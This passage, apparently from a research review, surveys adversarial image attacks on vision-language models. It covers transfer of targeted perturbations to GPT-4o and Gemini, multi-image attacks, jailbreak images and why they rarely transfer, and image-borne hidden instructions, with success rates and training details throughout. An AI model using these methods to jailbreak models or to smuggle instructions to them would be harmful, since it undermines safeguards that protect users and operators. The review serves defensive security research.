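On new photographs, their method beat the best earlier one by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. A perturbation that transfers to a new model may not transfer to a new photograph. FOA-Attack's perturbations worked on GPT-4o 93% of the time without access to the model's weights, but almost never on a different photograph. *AnyAttack* did poorly on both sets of photographs, which is another reason to suspect the decoder in Liu and Lao's experiment.

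Perturbations trained on more photographs worked much more often on new ones. On GPT-4o, success on new photographs was 9% after training on two photographs, 27% with five, 42% with ten and 62% with 20. Success on the training photographs fell from 95% with two to 86% with 20. A perturbation that must work on many photographs can't rely on details that help on only one of them, as is also true of classifier perturbations. Success on new photographs was still rising at 20, so a larger training set might raise it further.

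The threshold of 0.3 is fairly lenient, and the average similarity on new photographs was only 0.27 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target picture's three keywords in 52% of cases and all three in 10%, so the perturbation often conveys the main subject but seldom the whole scene.

Two parts of the method produced most of the improvement. The crops raised success on GPT-4o from 38% to 51%, and the prepared starting point raised it from 52% to 62%. Giving more weight to matching parts of the photograph added only one point.

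GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are no longer current models. But in 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues fooled six commercial models with perturbations that also make one picture look like another.

In all these tests, an attack succeeds if the model responds as if it had been given a different picture. If the target picture shows a cat, the model may say there is a cat in the photograph, but the attacker doesn't control the wording of its answer to the question. The attacker therefore has no direct way to make the model recommend a product or write a link.

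### Wrong answers about several pictures

A second method from January 2026, *LAMP*, only tries to make models answer wrongly. It assumes that a user gives a model several pictures at once and that the attacker controls only some of them. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues trained two perturbations on an open model called Mantis-CLIP, using 17,000 examples and a budget of 12/255.

The training lowers the probability of the correct answer and pushes the model's internal activations away from their normal values. It also makes the model's representations of the unaltered pictures and the text attend more to the altered pictures, so that the damage spreads to them. A further term weakens the link between each picture and its number in the prompt. Without it, the attack might work only when the altered picture came first.

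Any incorrect answer counted as a success. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the average success rate was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier method in each case. The average was 59.7% on NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two pictures is true, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time.

Some of the apparent transfer could also come from mistakes the models would have made anyway. The average was 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP, where the perturbation was trained, but 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat, where it was not. A perturbation normally works best on the model it was trained on, so Qwen-VL-Chat may be worse at questions about several pictures. The gain over other attacks on the same questions is better evidence that the method works.

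Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026) also don't try to force a chosen output in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their perturbation pushes a picture's features away from those of its caption, and a separate attack replaces one word of the text. They designed both for tasks such as finding the caption that belongs to a picture.

### Training on two models and testing on a third

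Bailey and colleagues tested whether a picture that forces their constant reply on one model would also work on another. No picture trained on LLaVA or BLIP-2 worked on the other model. They then trained one picture on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together by adding the two models' losses. It forced the exact sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but 0% on BLIP-2.

Bailey and colleagues tried several step sizes and starting pictures and reported the run with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2, so the failure isn't due to an unlucky choice of training settings. InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 also use the same kind of image encoder, which was not enough for the perturbation to transfer.

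The loss on BLIP-2 fell during training from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which Bailey and colleagues take as a sign that training on more models might eventually work. If the loss is an average over tokens, a fall from 5 to 3 raises the typical probability of each correct token from 0.7% to 5%. Even then, a sentence of a dozen tokens would have a probability of less than one in a trillion. This progress is therefore too small to show up in an exact-match score, and it is still far from a working attack.

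### More than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, tests whether training a perturbation on more models helps it transfer to new ones. They used over 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built. Most belong to the Prismatic family, whose members combine different image encoders and language models, so they could check which shared parts help transfer.

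They trained each picture on pairs of harmful requests and helpful answers, with no limit on the perturbation. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and how useful the replies were. They compared each trained picture with the same picture before training, to exclude the effect of simply adding a picture.

The attack always worked on the model the picture was trained on, including for requests held out of training. It usually took fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. But pictures trained on one model had little or no effect on any other, even if the two models shared an image encoder or a language model.

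Pictures trained on eight models together worked on all eight but on none of the models outside the set. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so the extra models evidently did little to restrict the search.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for transfer between models that were almost the same:

| Difference between the training model and the new model | Result on the new model |
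|---|---|
| Extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the training model |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | Score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| An extra first stage that trains only the connecting layer | No transfer |

Training the perturbation on eight close relatives of the new model made it transfer strongly. Scores came close to the maximum, except on the model with the extra training stage, where the attack still failed. An attacker would rarely have eight models that similar to a commercial one.

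Success declined with further training, whereas Schlarmann and Hein's stock pictures worked about as well on two fine-tuned versions of a model as on the original, which they were trained on. Fine-tuning may change a finished model less than continued training changes a model that has been trained on its data only once.

### Conflicting claims of transfer

Rahmatullaev and colleagues report some transfer between less similar models. They trained a picture on Phi, Qwen and Llama together, and it raised the share of unsafe replies from LLaVA, which they hadn't used in training. However, LLaVA already gave unsafe replies to 18.5% of requests without the trained picture. If those requests had no picture at all, part of the rise could come from adding any picture. The result also depended on which models they combined in training.

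Schaeffer and colleagues examined a similar claim by Niu and colleagues, who had reported transfer to several open models. Niu and colleagues counted any reply as a success unless it began with a refusal from a list, so nonsense counted too. They gave no success rates for the models without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of Niu and colleagues' example requests without a picture, the model gave almost the same harmful answer.

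Liu and Lao tested one of their two exact matches on GPT-4o by hand. The model detected distortion in the screenshot, read the Python code correctly and didn't output the web address. One trial is very little evidence, but the result is consistent with the larger studies.

### Too much freedom in the pixels?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the optimiser has so many possible pictures to choose from that it can easily find one that exploits peculiarities of the training models. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 brightness values, which makes about $10^{1,900,000}$ possible pictures, while a text attack with 20 tokens has about $10^{100}$ possible strings.

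The number of pixels an attacker can adjust can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on classifiers and Lu and colleagues' perturbations also adjust huge numbers of them. Their perturbation budgets rule out most possible pictures but still leave far more options than a text attack has. The effect the attacker is trying to produce must also matter.

### Attacking the input or the representation

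Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representation usually can't. They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and multiplies them by weights $w$ to get its output. A second network gives the same output for every input but stores the information differently:

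$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{T}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = f(x)$$

Here $Q$ is a matrix that mixes the internal numbers, for example by rotating them. Any change to $x$ has the same effect on both networks, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the internal numbers, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

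If $Q$ is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network is as likely to move the second network's output in the wrong direction as in the right one. The average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first, or 1.2% when $H = 4{,}096$.

Tests on real networks agree with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then made universal perturbations to force a chosen label. Pixel perturbations worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on the ones used to make them, while perturbations of the internal layers did much worse.

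This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" perturbations, which rarely produced their label on other networks. But those networks had different designs. Gupta and colleagues used networks of the same design and allowed much larger changes, with limits from 0.25 to 1.0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit is about 64/255.

Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a language model comply with harmful requests. The prompts mostly had no effect on other models that use vectors of the same length. They transferred only between models with very similar internal representations.

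In their last tests, they trained a text suffix on two Prismatic VLMs and tested it on 14 others, with no picture in the input. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100%, and was apparently higher on those with the same language model as the training models. Sharing an image encoder made little difference. Gupta and colleagues also produced jailbreak pictures that did transfer, but only between VLMs whose visual vectors were arranged in a similar way after conversion for the language model. This fits the earlier success with eight closely related models. It may also explain the failure on the model with the extra training stage, since that stage changes the layer that does the conversion.

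But the proof itself doesn't predict that pictures will fail to transfer. All VLMs take pixels as input, so if two VLMs gave the same output for every picture and prompt, the same adversarial picture would fool both. Gupta and colleagues treat pictures as attacks on the representation because the language model receives them as vectors, much like a soft prompt. For this to explain the failures, VLMs must respond alike to ordinary pictures but differently to the unusual vectors that an attack produces. That is an extra assumption, though a plausible one, since VLMs are trained only to handle ordinary pictures.

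### Changing what the model sees or what it does

Bailey and colleagues had already suggested a different distinction, between attacks that change the data in a picture, meaning what it appears to show, and attacks that hide an instruction in it. The attacks that transferred to commercial models in 2023 were of the first kind, and their own were of the second. Every useful image encoder has to represent a cat in a way that its language model can recognise, so a perturbation that produces the features of a cat in several public encoders may well do so in another. But ordinary training doesn't lead different models to use the same visual vectors for "write this sentence".

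The newer results mostly fit this account. Lu and colleagues changed what two of the three commercial models they tested recognized in more than half of new photographs, while Schaeffer and colleagues could barely transfer jailbreaks between open models that shared major parts. Changes of tone seem to fall in between, since Zhang and colleagues' self-interpreting images worked on other open models but hardly at all on GPT-4o.

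The distinction may also explain why errors transfer between VLMs more easily than forced text does, much as errors transferred between classifiers more easily than a chosen label did. Forced text appears only if the altered content leads the VLM to write that particular sentence.

However, the successful and unsuccessful studies also used different methods. Lu and colleagues trained on image encoders, cropped the pictures at random and limited the perturbation. Schaeffer and colleagues trained through whole VLMs with no limit, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might transfer better. A fairer comparison would use the same training models, crops and perturbation limit for both goals.

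A picture of a written sentence would be a useful intermediate case, because many VLMs can read text in pictures. If a perturbation could make a commercial model read the sentence, the model might repeat it or even follow it as an instruction. Lu and colleagues took their target pictures from the everyday photographs in COCO, so their results don't show whether this would work.
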